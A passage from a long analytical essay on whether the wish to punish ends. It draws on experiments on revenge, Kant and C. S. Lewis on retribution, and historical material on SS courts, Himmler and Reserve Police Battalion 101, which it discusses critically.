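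Gollwitzer and Denzler (2009), in *What makes revenge satisfactory*, tested both hypotheses without relying on avengers' reports of their feelings. They measured how readily aggressive words came to mind compared with other words, on the theory that aggressive words come to mind easily while a person has an aggressive goal and less easily once he has achieved it. The results supported the understanding hypothesis. The goal seemed most complete when people had chosen revenge and the offender signalled that he understood why. Without that understanding, according to In-Mind's *On the dark and bright sides to vengeance*, revenge did not make aggressive thoughts any less accessible. This method comes closer to measuring the wish to punish than any mood rating does, and the results suggest that the wish can end.

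*What makes revenge sweet?* (Jarrett, 2011) describes three later experiments by Gollwitzer, Meder and Schmitt. In the first, 83 students received an unfairly harsh mark from an invented partner. They were just as satisfied when a lottery cost the partner money as when they had the chance to punish him deliberately, which favours comparative suffering. But students who took revenge tended to be more satisfied if they received a message suggesting that he had seen his error. In the second experiment, the partner's bad luck satisfied people only if he acknowledged that he had deserved it. In the third, the partner claimed most of the raffle tickets they had earned together. Students who took revenge were more satisfied than those who let it pass, but only if he showed that he understood the punishment.

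In *Get the Message* (2014), Funk, McGeer and Gollwitzer went on to separate understanding a punishment from accepting it. Princeton University's *Victims want to change, not just punish, offenders* (2014) describes one of their experiments, in which students solved anagrams for ten cents each alongside a computer posing as a person. The computer always solved one fewer and then asked for all the money. Most students had the option to reduce its share. Those who did received no reply, a reply in which their supposed partner acknowledged the greed but saw nothing wrong with it, or a reply in which the partner admitted the greed had been wrong.

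Punishment satisfied the students only when the offender admitted wrongdoing. After an unrepentant reply or silence, they were as dissatisfied as people who had never had the chance to punish. This may explain part of the free-rider result, because the free rider never replied to being fined, but it doesn't explain why the punishers felt worse than people who could not punish. The two projects' findings also differ on whether people can predict how satisfied they will be. Funk and colleagues found that people could do so accurately once they knew whether the offender would respond.

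These student victims wanted to change the offender, so they were not pure retributivists. *Examining Consequentialist Punishment Motives in One-Shot Social Dilemmas* points out that someone who punishes only because the offender deserves it should be equally satisfied whatever effect the punishment has on him. Wanting to change him gives punishment a stopping point that doesn't depend on boredom or a fixed amount of suffering. Fischer, Twardawski and colleagues (2022) likewise found that a message of moral change did more for victims than one that restored their sense of power.

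But this end depends on the offender. If he refuses to repent, or the punisher doesn't believe his repentance, the punisher may see a reason to continue. Funk said her research had left open the question of when people accept a change as authentic. An interrogator who wants sincere remorse could carry on far longer than one who only wants the offender to serve five years.

### Seeing the offender in pain

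In *What stops revenge taking?*, Eder, Mitschke and Gollwitzer (2020) gave people a second chance to punish, which the earlier experiments lacked. Their volunteers played an online reaction game against invented opponents, all men. In the key rounds, the volunteer lost three times, and after each loss she heard a loud blast of noise that the opponent had supposedly chosen. She then won twice, and each time could blast him at a volume from 1 to 5. After her first blast, she watched a silent video of his reaction. The researchers recorded how much she changed the volume for the second blast.

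When the opponent seemed to be in pain, the second blast was about 0.6 of a step lower in all four experiments. When he stayed calm, it was 0.06 to 0.40 of a step lower. Having punished him once had little effect by itself, and less than seeing that it had hurt. The difference between pain and calm was not significant in every experiment, but it was clear when the researchers combined the four. The sadists in the noise experiments, by contrast, enjoyed themselves more when they believed they had caused real pain.

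Volunteers did not respond to an angry opponent with louder blasts. This is mildly reassuring about the unrepentant prisoner, since anger at a punishment suggests that he doesn't accept it. Sadness had no clear effect either. Volunteers relented when they saw an opponent in pain, but in one experiment, when some angry opponents also rated the noise as very painful, the rating made no difference to the next blast.

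When punishment is delegated, the person who orders it does not see the victim's pain. An official who reads in a report that a prisoner suffered gets the kind of information that had no effect in this experiment, although the researchers tested it only in combination with an angry face. Seeing the victim's pain may restrain people who punish face to face, and a long chain of command would remove that restraint.

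The reason pain has this effect is uncertain. Eder and colleagues suggest that the volunteers may have felt the offender had suffered enough, pitied him, or felt guilty, and only the first of these would be discharge. The volunteers had chosen volumes well below those they had endured, so they weren't trying to return the same blast. About four in five were women. The researchers excluded the 57 volunteers who had not retaliated, so the results describe how avengers stop, not how common they are.

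### Bystanders who pay to punish

Revenge can't show that people punish from a general duty, because the person taking revenge has a personal grievance. Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher (2004) therefore studied players who had lost nothing. In one of their games, a player could share 100 points with a partner who had none, while a third player watched and could spend his own points to reduce the first player's total. Almost two-thirds of the onlookers punished unfair sharing, and they punished more as it became more unfair. Joseph Henrich and colleagues (2006) ran games of this kind in 15 societies, including small-scale ones. They found some willingness to pay to punish in every society, but it varied widely.

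A bystander who fines a cheat might still hope to teach him a lesson. Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr (2014), in *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence*, ruled this out by letting people punish in secret. In their game, two players could each entrust five Swiss francs to a third, the trustee, who received several times as much. He chose how much to return to one of them, from nothing to half of what he had received from that player, and a computer decided what the other got back. One of these two players, the punisher, then received five more francs and could spend any of it on fining the trustee, who lost twenty centimes for every ten spent.

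In half of the conditions, the trustee would learn whether the punisher had fined him. In the other half he would not, and he couldn't work it out from his pay because he didn't know how much he had started with. The punishers had to pass a quiz showing that they understood this. The punisher was sometimes the person the trustee had cheated and sometimes a bystander. All 111 punishers were men, and each played 54 games with different partners.

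Victims and bystanders both paid to fine trustees who had kept everything, even when the trustees would never know. They fined less when a computer had made the choice, so neither spite nor a dislike of unequal pay fully explains the secret fines. Bystanders punished less often than victims and spent less. The evidence that bystanders fined in secret is also weaker, because the link between how unfair the trustee was and how much bystanders paid fell just short of statistical significance. Both groups punished more when the trustee would find out.

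A secret fine can't teach the offender anything or win an apology from him. It is retribution in the strict sense, and its use shows that people will punish even without the repentance that Funk's students found so satisfying. This supports premise 3 to some degree, because the wish to punish evidently doesn't depend on a reward that the punisher can be denied. It also supports premise 5, since the averages would not show the motive unless many of these people had it.

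The men may not have felt a duty to punish. When Crockett and colleagues asked them why they had punished, the men rated retribution at only 1.75 on a five-point scale and deterrence at 3.06. The retribution ratings were unrelated to how much a man spent on secret fines. A man who fines a stranger in secret and then denies that he wanted retribution is hardly obeying a principle he recognizes. He is also a poor model for the fanatic, who professes his principle loudly.

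Punishment by bystanders may also be less impersonal than it appears. Krasnow and colleagues (2016) found that people who see someone mistreat others infer that he would mistreat them too, and punish him on that basis. When they have information about how he would treat them personally, that information drives the punishment instead. The researchers concluded that the human urge to punish evolved to protect personal interests. If that is right, a bystander should no longer want to punish an offender who has become harmless, whereas a retributive official should still want to.

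Other motives for punishing also have stopping points. Bone and Raihani's *Human punishment is motivated by both a desire for revenge and a desire for equality* identifies two motives, and the second would end once the offender was no better off than anyone else. Groups, perhaps the closest thing to an institution in a laboratory, seem to care about results. In *Third-Party Punishment* (2014), groups of bystanders punished more when the penalty could deter than when it could only be retributive. A court that thought this way would have less reason to continue punishing once punishment no longer deterred anyone.

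### Pleasure in punishing

In a 2004 study, Dominique de Quervain and colleagues scanned the brains of people who were deciding whether to punish another player for breaking a social norm. They found activity in the dorsal striatum, a region closely linked to reward, and people with more activity there were willing to pay more to punish. These results seemed to weaken the contrast between the torturer and the official. If upholding a norm is rewarding, the official may also have an appetite for punishing, which can fade.

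The scans don't prove that people punish for pleasure. As Carlsmith and colleagues note, they cover the minute before the decision, so they correspond to the forecasters' expectation of feeling good rather than the punishers' low mood. Crockett and colleagues add that the striatum also responds to distant benefits, such as better behaviour in future, and sometimes to unpleasant outcomes, so activity there doesn't prove that anyone felt pleasure. Even if people did feel pleasure, that wouldn't show they punished for the sake of it, just as someone who repays a debt may enjoy being free of it without having borrowed the money for that enjoyment.

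A better test is to change what people expect to feel and see whether they still punish. In an experiment that Carlsmith and colleagues describe, angry students who believed that aggression relieves anger were more aggressive than others, but not if they thought they had taken a pill that froze their mood. They were aggressive partly to improve their mood. According to In-Mind, however, Gollwitzer and Bushman later found that participants punished a wrongdoer whether or not they expected to feel better. People apparently punish both to feel better and for other reasons, and those other reasons would remain if punishing stopped being pleasant.

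Researchers have also looked for pleasure after punishment. *Get the Message* and the free-rider game relied on people's own reports, but *Sweet Revenge Feels Less Bitter* used an indirect measure of feeling taken straight after a blast of noise. People who sought revenge reacted more positively after punishing someone who had provoked them than after punishing someone who hadn't, but punishing either one produced less positive reactions than punishing nobody. The science news service idw quotes the conclusion that revenge "is neither wholly sweet nor wholly bitter". On this evidence, a brief pleasure makes the experience less unpleasant, but it is still unpleasant overall.

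The brief pleasure could still matter if it trains people to punish. Mitschke found in her doctoral dissertation that avengers reacted positively to signs of suffering that matched the punishment they had chosen. She relates this to theories in which successful aggression becomes a habit through reward. Such a habit would resemble the opponent-process account of sadism, in which cruelty becomes more enjoyable with practice, and would make the official more like the torturer over time.

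Some people feel better after hurting someone, even someone who did nothing to them. In *Emotional Regulation of Displaced Aggression in Provocative Situations*, Lin, Cheng and colleagues (2024) had one opponent blast Chinese schoolchildren aged 12 to 14 with noise, then let the children attack a different opponent who had done nothing. After strong provocation, the 31 children in the first experiment felt better once they had attacked the innocent opponent. The study had no group who were provoked and then did nothing, so some of the children may have felt better because the opponent who provoked them was gone. Time alone may also have helped, since everyone's mood improved over ten minutes in the free-rider game. The children cannot have been acting on desert, because their victim had done nothing to deserve the attack.

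People distinguish between taking pleasure in revenge and being satisfied with it. In a survey reported by Medical Xpress (2024), participants judged imaginary avengers. They saw satisfied avengers as more capable than avengers who felt bad or people who took no revenge, but they saw avengers who felt pleasure as particularly immoral. The researchers suggest that pleasure makes the avenger's motive look selfish. This judgment gives punishers a reason to hide enjoyment from themselves and from psychologists, so the low questionnaire scores for pleasure and retribution may be underestimates.

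### Beyond a single punishment

All these experiments used small stakes. The fines amounted to a few dollars or francs, the noise lasted seconds, and most of the punishers were students who would never meet the person they punished. The offender had usually committed one minor offence. Someone who stops punishing after a $1.53 fine for a spoiled game may not stop as readily when the offence is murder. The person imposing that fine also had to pay to do so, which an official does not, and may have stopped because of the cost before feeling that justice was done.

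More importantly, nobody in these experiments could punish without limit. Eder and colleagues compared only two blasts in a row. The men in Crockett's experiment punished over many games, but they faced a new partner each time and only one game counted for payment. A test of premise 3 would need to let people punish the same offender for as long as they liked, at no cost, and record whether they stopped on their own. A test of premise 6 would also need to let them use increasingly severe punishments.

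In games with several rounds, players who are punished can retaliate. The magazine Reason describes experiments by Simon Gächter and colleagues in 16 societies, where players could fine those who contributed too little to a common fund. Players fined free riders in every society, but some free riders fined their punishers in return. Players in Muscat, Greece and Saudi Arabia were the most vengeful. Over a longer period, punishment also increased cooperation, which leaves fewer free riders to punish.

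Retaliation has the opposite effect, because it creates new offences. Suppose a player fines a free rider three dollars, and the free rider considers this unjust and takes three dollars back. The first player now has a new wrong to punish. Each player may think his own fines are no more than the other deserves, but the number of offences, *N*, increases with every exchange, so the total can keep rising even though *d* stays at three dollars.

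## Kant's last prisoner and C. S. Lewis's warning

Players who retaliate against each other decide for themselves what the other person deserves, which is one reason their fines can go on indefinitely. Philosophers who defend retribution have long proposed that a court fix the penalty by a rule. If this works, a duty to punish has a built-in limit, and premise 3 (that such a duty has no point of fullness) is less alarming than it sounds. Immanuel Kant described a duty to punish that remains when punishment no longer benefits anyone, but he also said where it ends. C. S. Lewis warned of tormentors who never stop, but he did so while defending retribution.

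### The island

Kant's example comes from his *Doctrine of Right* (1797), published in English as *Kant's Philosophy of Law*. The people of an island agree to dissolve their society and scatter across the world, but one murderer remains in their prison. Kant holds that they must execute him before they leave, so that he gets what his deeds deserve and "bloodguilt" does not cling to the people for failing to punish him.

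The usual reasons for punishing the murderer no longer apply, because the islanders will soon have no society for him to threaten and no neighbours to deter. He might kill again wherever he lands, but Kant doesn't rely on this. Kant thinks a court must find a man guilty and punishable before anyone may consider what good the punishment could do. He is just as strict about leniency. If doctors proposed sparing a condemned man who agreed to dangerous experiments and survived them, the court should reject the proposal with scorn, however much medicine might gain.

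Nobody has to enjoy the execution either. In *How can punishment be justified?*, Duindam quotes a passage in which Kant forbids anyone to punish out of hatred and calls forgiveness a duty. Kant did expect onlookers to feel some satisfaction, and in *The Symbol of Justice* Thomason quotes his remark that "the impartial spectator rejoices" when a violent villain fails to escape punishment. But the islanders would have to carry out the sentence even if it sickened them. Volunteers in the noise-blast experiments relented when they saw an opponent in pain, and Kant would have thought this a fault in a judge. He accused Cesare Beccaria, an opponent of the death penalty, of compassionate sentimentality.

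One could reply that the islanders gain something, because the execution frees them from bloodguilt. Thomason found three other passages about bloodguilt in Kant's published work and drafts, and argues that Kant used it as a symbol of how strongly people feel that wickedness must be punished. In one passage, if a criminal escapes punishment, either he must suffer after death or his descendants must suffer for it. Thomason takes Kant to be describing how people think about justice, not recommending that they punish the innocent. Someone who took the passage literally would think that the duty to punish continued after the offender's death and extended to his children.

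### Kant's limits on punishment

Kant places several restrictions on the punisher. The penalty must equal the wrong, so that anyone who steals from another steals from himself, and anyone who kills another kills himself. Kant didn't always mean this literally. A rich man might think insulting a poorer one is worth paying a fine, so the court should make him apologize and kiss the other man's hand. That way, his pride suffers roughly as his victim's did.

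Only a public court may apply this rule, not private individuals acting on their own judgment of what someone deserves. Vilhauer, in *Five Perspectives on Holding Wrongdoers Responsible in Kant*, connects this with Kant's demand for exactness in public law. People can't reasonably be expected to accept others' authority to coerce them unless they know how far it extends.

The court must also spare the condemned man any maltreatment that would degrade the humanity in him. If a man has tortured a hundred people to death, equality alone would seem to allow the state to torture him a hundred times over, if it could keep him alive. Under this restriction, Kant allows one execution, without torture.

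Suppose the island's court has convicted three murderers and the islanders have already executed two. In the earlier notation, *N* is 3, *d* is one death, and the total deserved, *T*, is three deaths. One death is still outstanding, and executing the last prisoner reduces that to zero. A storm then wrecks the islanders' boats, so they stay for another fifty years and build a stronger government with a bigger prison. If nobody commits a new crime, that government has nobody to punish. Executing a fourth person would be the kind of wrong that the court exists to punish.

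The islanders' duty to punish outlasted every practical reason for punishing, but a single execution fulfilled it. The duty's persistence supports premise 3, since an appetite would have faded. However, the fact that one execution was enough counts against the conclusion the argument draws from that premise, because a torturer on the same island would still have had a motive to continue.

Kant's limits on punishment work less well when many people are guilty. He says that everyone who takes part in a murder or orders it should die, however many they are. But he imagines a case with so many accomplices that executing them all would leave the state short of subjects and deaden the public's feelings by making justice look like a slaughterhouse. In that emergency the sovereign may choose a lesser penalty, such as deportation. Kant treats this as an act of royal prerogative that no general law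 could authorize. On desert alone, the executions would keep increasing with the number of guilty people. They stop because the state needs people and cares how the survivors feel, and a government might do neither.

### Lewis's robber baron

In *The Humanitarian Theory of Punishment*, Lewis suggests that it may be better to live under robber barons than under all-powerful moral busybodies. He writes that a robber baron's cruelty "may sometimes sleep" and that the baron may eventually have enough loot to satisfy his greed. People who torment others in order to improve them never stop, in Lewis's view, because their conscience approves of what they are doing. Bentham had made much the same point about fanaticism.

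The passage nearly summarizes the argument about sadism and duty, but its wording doesn't quite fit premise 1, that sadistic pleasure fades. Lewis says the baron's greed may be satisfied, but his cruelty only sleeps and may return. At most, this supports the claim that sadistic pleasure pauses, and the records of serial murder could support about as much.

The tormentors in Lewis's warning are not retributivists either. Koritansky (2023), in *The Moral Basis of Criminal Punishment*, dates Lewis's essay to 1949 and describes it as a defence of the traditional retributive theory. Lewis was attacking what he called the Humanitarian theory, which holds that punishing people because they deserve it is barbarous revenge, and that the only proper aims are to deter others and to mend the offender. Its supporters often add that crime is a kind of illness, so mending the offender means curing him,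 and the cure is as compulsory as punishment.

Lewis wrote the essay in response to a letter in a left-wing weekly. The correspondent wanted the law to treat a certain offence as a disease, and complained that offenders left prison at the end of their term, returned to their old surroundings and probably relapsed. Lewis noticed that the correspondent was objecting to their release. A fixed sentence reflects, to some extent, the community's view of what the offender deserves, whereas a cure lasts until the experts who administer it declare it complete.

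Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose that a thief deserves two years in prison. A retributive judge has to release him after two. Now suppose instead that doctors examine him once a year, and that each time there is a probability *c* that they pronounce him cured. His average stay in years is

*A* = 1 / *c*.

If *c* is 10%, he will spend an average of ten years in the institution, with about a 12% chance of still being there after twenty. If the doctors are harder to convince and *c* is 2%, the average rises to fifty years, longer than many prisoners would live. This can happen even if none of the doctors is cruel or wants him to suffer.

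Deterrence has a similar problem, because the right penalty is whichever one works. Duindam imagines a law that imposes death for driving more than ten miles an hour over the speed limit. It might save more lives than it took, and most people would still find it far too harsh. Lewis adds that an exemplary punishment can work even if the man punished is innocent, as long as the public believes he did it.

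Yet Lewis himself says that the treatment ends when the captors succeed or the patient learns to fool them. If a powerful state found a quicker treatment, it could release each patient sooner, so more power might mean less suffering for each person. The danger would then be the number of patients, since rulers could, as Lewis warns, call any inconvenient opinion a disease. He pictures prominent Christians vanishing overnight into "Institutions for the Treatment of the Ideologically Unsound".

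His essay therefore supports premise 3 for one kind of moralized punishment and opposes it for another. The healer persists partly because he thinks he is doing right. But a retributive judge also thinks he is doing right, and Lewis thinks the judge will stop. The difference must be that the judge aims at a deserved amount and the healer doesn't. That amount may be large, since Lewis says that punishing us because we deserve it, "however severely", at least treats us as human beings.

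### The replies to Lewis

Lewis published the essay in an Australian quarterly because, he said, he could not get a hearing for it in England. Babbage recounts the ensuing debate in *C. S. Lewis and the Humanitarian Theory of Punishment*. Norval Morris and Donald Buckle, who worked in the new criminology department at the University of Melbourne, replied in *Humanitarian Theory of Punishment* (1953). They agreed that nobody should have absolute power, and that putting a man in a white coat does not reduce his "sadistic potentialities". They proposed keeping the experts answerable to the courts and letting prisoners appeal to a judge at any time.

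They also accused Lewis of forgetting the people whom a dangerous offender might hurt next. Nobody objects to restricting the freedom of a patient with an infectious disease, they argued, and crime is a disease of society. They had no confidence in desert as a standard, and Christianity Today, which reported the exchange, quotes their complaint that Lewis assumed a "price-list of deserved punishments". Civilized societies, they said, use no such list for child offenders, habitual criminals or people on probation.

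Under this reply, the judge can stop the healer, but he still has to decide when a cure has gone on too long. If he asks only whether the prisoner is still dangerous, he will have to rely on the experts he is supposed to control. Morris and Buckle suggested two other restraints. The law should never deny the humanity of even the most depraved criminal, and it should take into account how badly we predict what people will do. Neither restraint depends on desert, so retribution isn't the only possible source of a limit, but a judge couldn't use either one to decide whether to release the thief after two years or ten.

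The Adelaide philosopher J. J. C. Smart took the criminologists' side. He thought Lewis had confused the question of whether an act conforms to a rule with the question of whether the rule is a good one. Smart held that a law needs only to promote the well-being of society, and that appeals to natural law or the Bible merely disguise dogmatism.

Lewis asked in return whether a community should pursue its happiness by any means. If so, frame-ups and witch-hunts are acceptable whenever they make enough people happy. But if even one act is ruled out, people are judging usefulness by some other standard. He said he would be glad if punishment also protected society and cured offenders. He asked only for "the prior condition of ill desert", meaning that a court should establish that a man deserved to lose his liberty before it considered the other aims.

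Taken literally, this allows too much. If desert is only a condition for sending the thief to prison, his captors could hold him for two years because he deserves it and for another eighteen to cure him. Lewis can hardly have meant that, given how strongly he had objected to indefinite sentences. But desert answers premise 3 only if it also sets a maximum sentence.

### Whether desert sets a ceiling

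Proportionality limits the official's punishments only if desert is finite, if someone other than the punisher fixes it, and if punishers obey the rule. Kant didn't think that guilt was always finite. Vilhauer points to a passage in Kant's book on religion where Kant argues that a wrong act expresses a general principle of conduct that covers endless other occasions for wrongdoing. The wrongdoer therefore bears infinite guilt before God and his own conscience, and must expect infinite punishment. A human court considers only the particular crime, so its penalties are finite.

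Kant's limit on punishment thus comes from a restriction on what courts may judge, not from the size of the guilt. An official who believed he was punishing on God's behalf would have no such limit, and some doctrines of hell hold that people can deserve infinite punishment.

Dahan Katz (2023), in *The Dogma of Opposing Welfare and Retribution*, argues that belief in desert restrains punishment. She writes that retributive theory can be a "bulwark" against evils such as mass incarceration, and that many present-day retributivists want the same reforms as their critics. She also answers the charge that retributivists should hope for more crime because they think it good when the guilty suffer. She replies that they hate the original wrong as much as anyone does and can support schooling, health care and early help for families that prevent it. She also denies that most of them think suffering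 good in itself. An official with these views would be pleased to have no one left to punish.

Her argument shows that a retributivist can consistently oppose severe sentences, but not that believing in desert makes people oppose them. James Whitman and Erin Kelly, two of the critics she discusses, blame the language of retribution for the harshness of American criminal justice. Dahan Katz replies that they have little evidence beyond correlations, but the claim that believing in desert restrains punishers needs evidence too. The record of American prison sentences is a better place to look for it than either theory.

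The critics also answer that desert provides no fixed scale, which was the point of Morris and Buckle's remark about a price-list. Duindam, who is sympathetic to much of Kant's view, admits there seems to be no easy and reliable way to work out how much suffering someone deserves. Yost, a philosopher who writes on Kant and capital punishment, says some critics doubt the rule of like for like is even coherent.

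Kant's treatment of theft shows the difficulty. He reasons that a thief makes everyone's property insecure, so the thief should lose all security in property himself. Since the thief now owns nothing and the state won't feed him for free, he must do forced labour, for a time or perhaps for life. Kant had promised that his rule would determine both the kind and the amount of punishment, but here it leaves the length of the sentence open.

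Ranking crimes by seriousness doesn't solve the problem. Suppose that three states impose the following prison terms, in years.

| Crime | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| Robbery | 4 | 12 | 40 |
| Murder | 20 | 60 | 200 |

All three treat murder as five times as serious as robbery and twenty times as serious as theft. The ratios don't show which is right about what offenders deserve. A legislature could move from A to C one step at a time and keep its punishments in proportion throughout. To rule this out, it would need at least one fixed point, such as Kant's penalty of death for murder, and a way of measuring other crimes against it.

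Much therefore depends on who decides. Lewis thought desert had an advantage over cure because ordinary people can judge whether a punishment is deserved, while only specialists can say whether a treatment works. He mentions eighteenth-century England, where some penalties so offended the public's moral sense that juries refused to convict, and reform eventually followed. This is the best practical evidence in his essay that desert can restrain a state, because jurors who thought the legal punishment excessive had the power to block it.

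Jurors who thought the law too lenient would have had no such effect, and a ruler who appoints the judges can avoid juries altogether. Kant's system offers little protection against such a ruler, because it gives the sovereign the right to punish and holds that nobody may punish him in turn, although he may lose his position. Lewis knew that the courts could fail in this way, since he remarks that any modern state can easily fake a trial.

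A judge who sincerely accepts proportionality may still apply it badly. The students angered by the film of an unpunished beating could have accepted it and still given a careless man the sentence that a malicious one deserved. Kant tried to guard against error by requiring the greatest possible certainty before a court punishes. Vilhauer argues that courts that took this standard seriously would inflict no retribution, because they could never be certain enough that anyone deserved it.

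## SS courts that punished cruelty but not mass killing

Kant told courts to execute condemned men without degrading maltreatment. In May 1943 the SS and Police Supreme Court in Munich drew a similar line, though the victims in its case had committed no crime. It convicted an SS officer, Max Täubner, for the savage way he and his men had murdered Jews, but said it had no objection to the murders themselves. If the SS really separated killing from cruelty, that would be strong evidence for premise 4, that people can delegate a duty and that whoever carries it out need feel nothing.

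### The verdict on Max Täubner

Täubner commanded an SS repair unit in occupied Ukraine. Other units were responsible for killing Jews, and nobody had ordered him to do it. According to *Unworthy Behavior* (2003), a journal article on the case, he and his men killed thousands of people anyway. One of his men, Walter Müller, tore small children from their mothers, held them in front of him with his left hand and shot them with the pistol in his right. Täubner collected photographs of the massacres, had shops develop them, and showed them to his wife and friends.

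The Holocaust History Project reproduces parts of the judgment. The judges began by excusing the killings. They wrote that the Jews "have to be exterminated" and that none of the dead was any great loss. They said Täubner should have left the killing to the units created for it, but they forgave him for thinking he was entitled to take part and accepted that "real hatred of the Jews" had driven him. They condemned his cruelty in the town of Alexandriya as unworthy of a German and an SS officer, and complained that he had let his men behave "like a savage horde". They also found him guilty of disobedience over the photographs, which could have endangered the Reich in the wrong hands.

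The court sentenced Täubner to ten years in prison and expelled him from the SS. Himmler, the head of the SS, pardoned him in January 1945 and sent him to the front. A week after the verdict, the SS dropped its cases against Müller and the others because it held that they had acted on Täubner's orders and bore only slight guilt.

Täubner had tried to justify his cruelty as retaliation for the pain that Jews had supposedly caused the German people. He claimed, in effect, that his victims deserved it. The judges rejected this plea. They wanted the killing to continue without cruelty, and they justified it as a necessity rather than as deserved punishment.

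The judgment also distinguishes killing from brutality more clearly than it distinguishes duty from pleasure. An officer who loved killing could have met the court's standard if he shot people quickly and took no photographs, while one who beat his victims out of hatred, without pleasure, would have failed it.

The objection to brutality may itself have been secondary to a fear of publicity. *Unworthy Behavior* argues that this fear was central to the case, and that if Täubner and his men hadn't boasted and sent photographs home, his superiors would have seen little more than "excessive zeal" and he might have escaped trial. The article calls this the only known case in which an SS officer was punished for killing Jews. One trial, brought largely to protect a secret, can show what the SS claimed to believe about cruelty, but not that the SS usually acted on that belief.

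### Guidance on motives

In October 1942 Horst Bender, Himmler's legal adviser, wrote to the SS judges with Himmler's ruling on men who shot Jews without orders. If the motive was purely political, the courts were not to punish the killer unless keeping order required it. If the motive was selfish, sadistic or sexual, they were to prosecute him, if necessary for murder or manslaughter.

Suppose two guards each shoot a prisoner without permission. One says he was ridding Germany of an enemy, and the other admits he enjoyed it. Under the guidance, the first will probably go free, while the second may be tried for murder. The SS preferred the official to the torturer, and its guidance put that distinction in writing.

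The rule was almost useless for finding out what either man felt, because any guard who knew it would claim a political motive. It also applied only to killings without orders, so a sadist who waited for an order could enjoy killing without breaking it. And the SS had practical reasons to discourage killing for pleasure or profit, since men who act on their own appetites are hard to command.

A defendant in the post-war trial of the Einsatzgruppen, the mobile units that shot Jews behind the eastern front, thought the same way. In the part of the judgment kept by the Harvard Law School Nuremberg Trials Project, he calls the burning of synagogues in November 1938 a "shame and a scandal" because nobody had ordered it. He would not say the same of Hitler's order to kill all Jews, because it came from the head of state. He later conceded that killing women and children was deplorable, but he still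 defended the killing of Jewish men. He cared far more about who had authorized an act than about the suffering it caused.

West German courts could also treat duty as an excuse. JTA's *Ex Nazi Who Admitted Ordering Murder of 400 Persons Is Acquitted* reports that an SS officer, Poehls, admitted ordering the murder of more than 400 men, women and children in Brest-Litovsk in 1942. A court in Kiel acquitted him because he had acted from a "sense of duty" and nobody had proved cruelty. Yet the court had seen his handwritten letters to his commander. He complained in them that mass shootings had spared some villagers, said there were partisans among them, and asked permission to shoot them. His unit later reported 417 people shot.

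Whatever Poehls felt, he asked to do more killing than others had assigned him, and he asked in the language of official business. His letters fit the argument's picture of the dutiful official better than Täubner's conduct does. Bender never stood trial. JTA's *Himmler's Legal Advisor Will Not Face Trial in West Germany* says that prosecutors dropped their investigation for lack of evidence, although the Nazi-hunter Simon Wiesenthal had given them his legal brief. Bender was by then practising law in Stuttgart.

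### Himmler at Posen

On 4 October 1943, less than five months after the Täubner verdict, Himmler spoke to senior SS officers in Posen (now Poznań). According to the National WWII Museum's *The Exterminationist Mindset*, he first used the official euphemism "evacuation", then said plainly that he meant the extermination of the Jewish people. He said most of his listeners knew what it was like to see 100, 500 or 1,000 corpses lying together. He said they had been through this and "remained decent", and that it had made them hard. He called the extermination the hardest of tasks and said they had done it "out of love" for their people.

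Himmler admitted that some men had fallen short when he said "except for cases of human weakness", in the translation published by 70 Voices. Like the guidance, he also ruled out selfish motives. He told the officers that the SS had a moral right to kill the Jews but no right to keep even a watch or a cigarette for themselves.

The speech suggests how a sense of duty could keep people killing even when they found it unpleasant. In the noise-blast experiments, volunteers relented when they saw that they had hurt someone. Himmler gave his officers a way to feel that kind of distress and carry on. In his account, a man's sickness at the sight of the bodies was proof of how much he was sacrificing, and carrying on was proof of his strength, so the revulsion that might have stopped him became a reason to admire himself. The historian Richard Breitman, whom Israel National News quotes, concluded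 that Himmler "remained in his own eyes a moralist to the end".

It is harder to tell how far his officers saw themselves in this way. Himmler was speaking as the German army retreated, to men he needed to keep loyal, and it was easy for him to praise their decency. The National WWII Museum doubts that duty was the only motive even for Himmler, because he showed sympathy for the killers and none for the dead. A man who only regretted a terrible necessity might have expressed some for the victims too. The Museum finds hatred in the speech as well as duty, though neither is evidence that he took pleasure in the killing.

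### Reserve Police Battalion 101

The best evidence about the people who carried out the orders comes from a unit of about 500 policemen. In *Ordinary Men*, first published in 1992, Browning (2024) asks why most of the men in Reserve Police Battalion 101 became killers. They were mostly middle-aged, working-class men from Hamburg, conscripted after the war began, and few had ever fired at an enemy. In July 1942, at the Polish village of Józefów, their commander, Major Trapp, told them in tears what they had to do and offered to excuse anyone who was not up to it. According to Publishers Weekly's review of the book, only a dozen accepted. The battalion shot 1,500 people there. Over sixteen months it shot some 38,000 Jews and sent 45,000 more to the gas chambers at Treblinka.

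Browning divides the men into three groups. A nucleus grew more enthusiastic over time and volunteered for firing squads and for hunts for Jews in hiding. A larger group shot people or cleared ghettos when assigned to, but did not look for opportunities to kill. The rest, perhaps 10% of the battalion and certainly no more than 20%, refused or evaded the killing. Browning gives no percentages for the first two groups, but since the second was larger than the first, it must have made up more than 40% of the battalion, and the first less than 45%.

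Sadists alone could not have supplied that many shooters. If about 7% of the battalion were sadists, as in the student samples, there would have been 35 of them, but Browning's figures imply at least 400 killers. Fear of punishment did not compel the rest either. Browning says that in hundreds of post-war trials, no defendant could document a case in which someone who refused to kill unarmed civilians suffered the dire punishment that defendants said they feared. The men in this battalion also knew that Trapp would protect those who refused.

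Some of those who went on killing suffered from it. Captain Hoffmann developed stomach cramps, which Browning thinks were at least partly a reaction to the murders. He could have used the illness to escape, but he hid it from his superiors because he wanted to keep his command. The cases of Hoffmann and Trapp support a slightly altered form of the second half of premise 4, since both men did feel something, but it made no difference to the victims.

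Dividing up the work reduced even this discomfort. At Józefów the policemen shot people at point-blank range. Later, at the largest massacres, the SS brought in other units to do the shooting, while the policemen guarded the perimeter or drove people from their homes. When they loaded people onto trains to Treblinka, the killing happened out of their sight, and they felt hardly any responsibility for it.

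Browning compares this with Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which a scientist told volunteers to give another person increasingly painful electric shocks. The shocks were fake and the victim was an actor. The share of volunteers who obeyed to the end depended on how near they were to the victim.

| Situation of the volunteer | Obeyed to the end |
|---|---|
| Helped with the procedure, but did not give the shocks | nearly all |
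| Heard the victim's protests | two-thirds |
| Heard and saw the victim | 40% |
| Had to force his hand onto the plate | 30% |

When volunteers could choose the shock level themselves, all but a few gave the mildest shocks. Few people therefore wanted to hurt the victim, though many were willing to do it for someone else. This is close to premise 4, but obedience fell when the person giving the shocks had to touch the victim, which shows a limit of delegation.

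### Whether the policemen acted from duty

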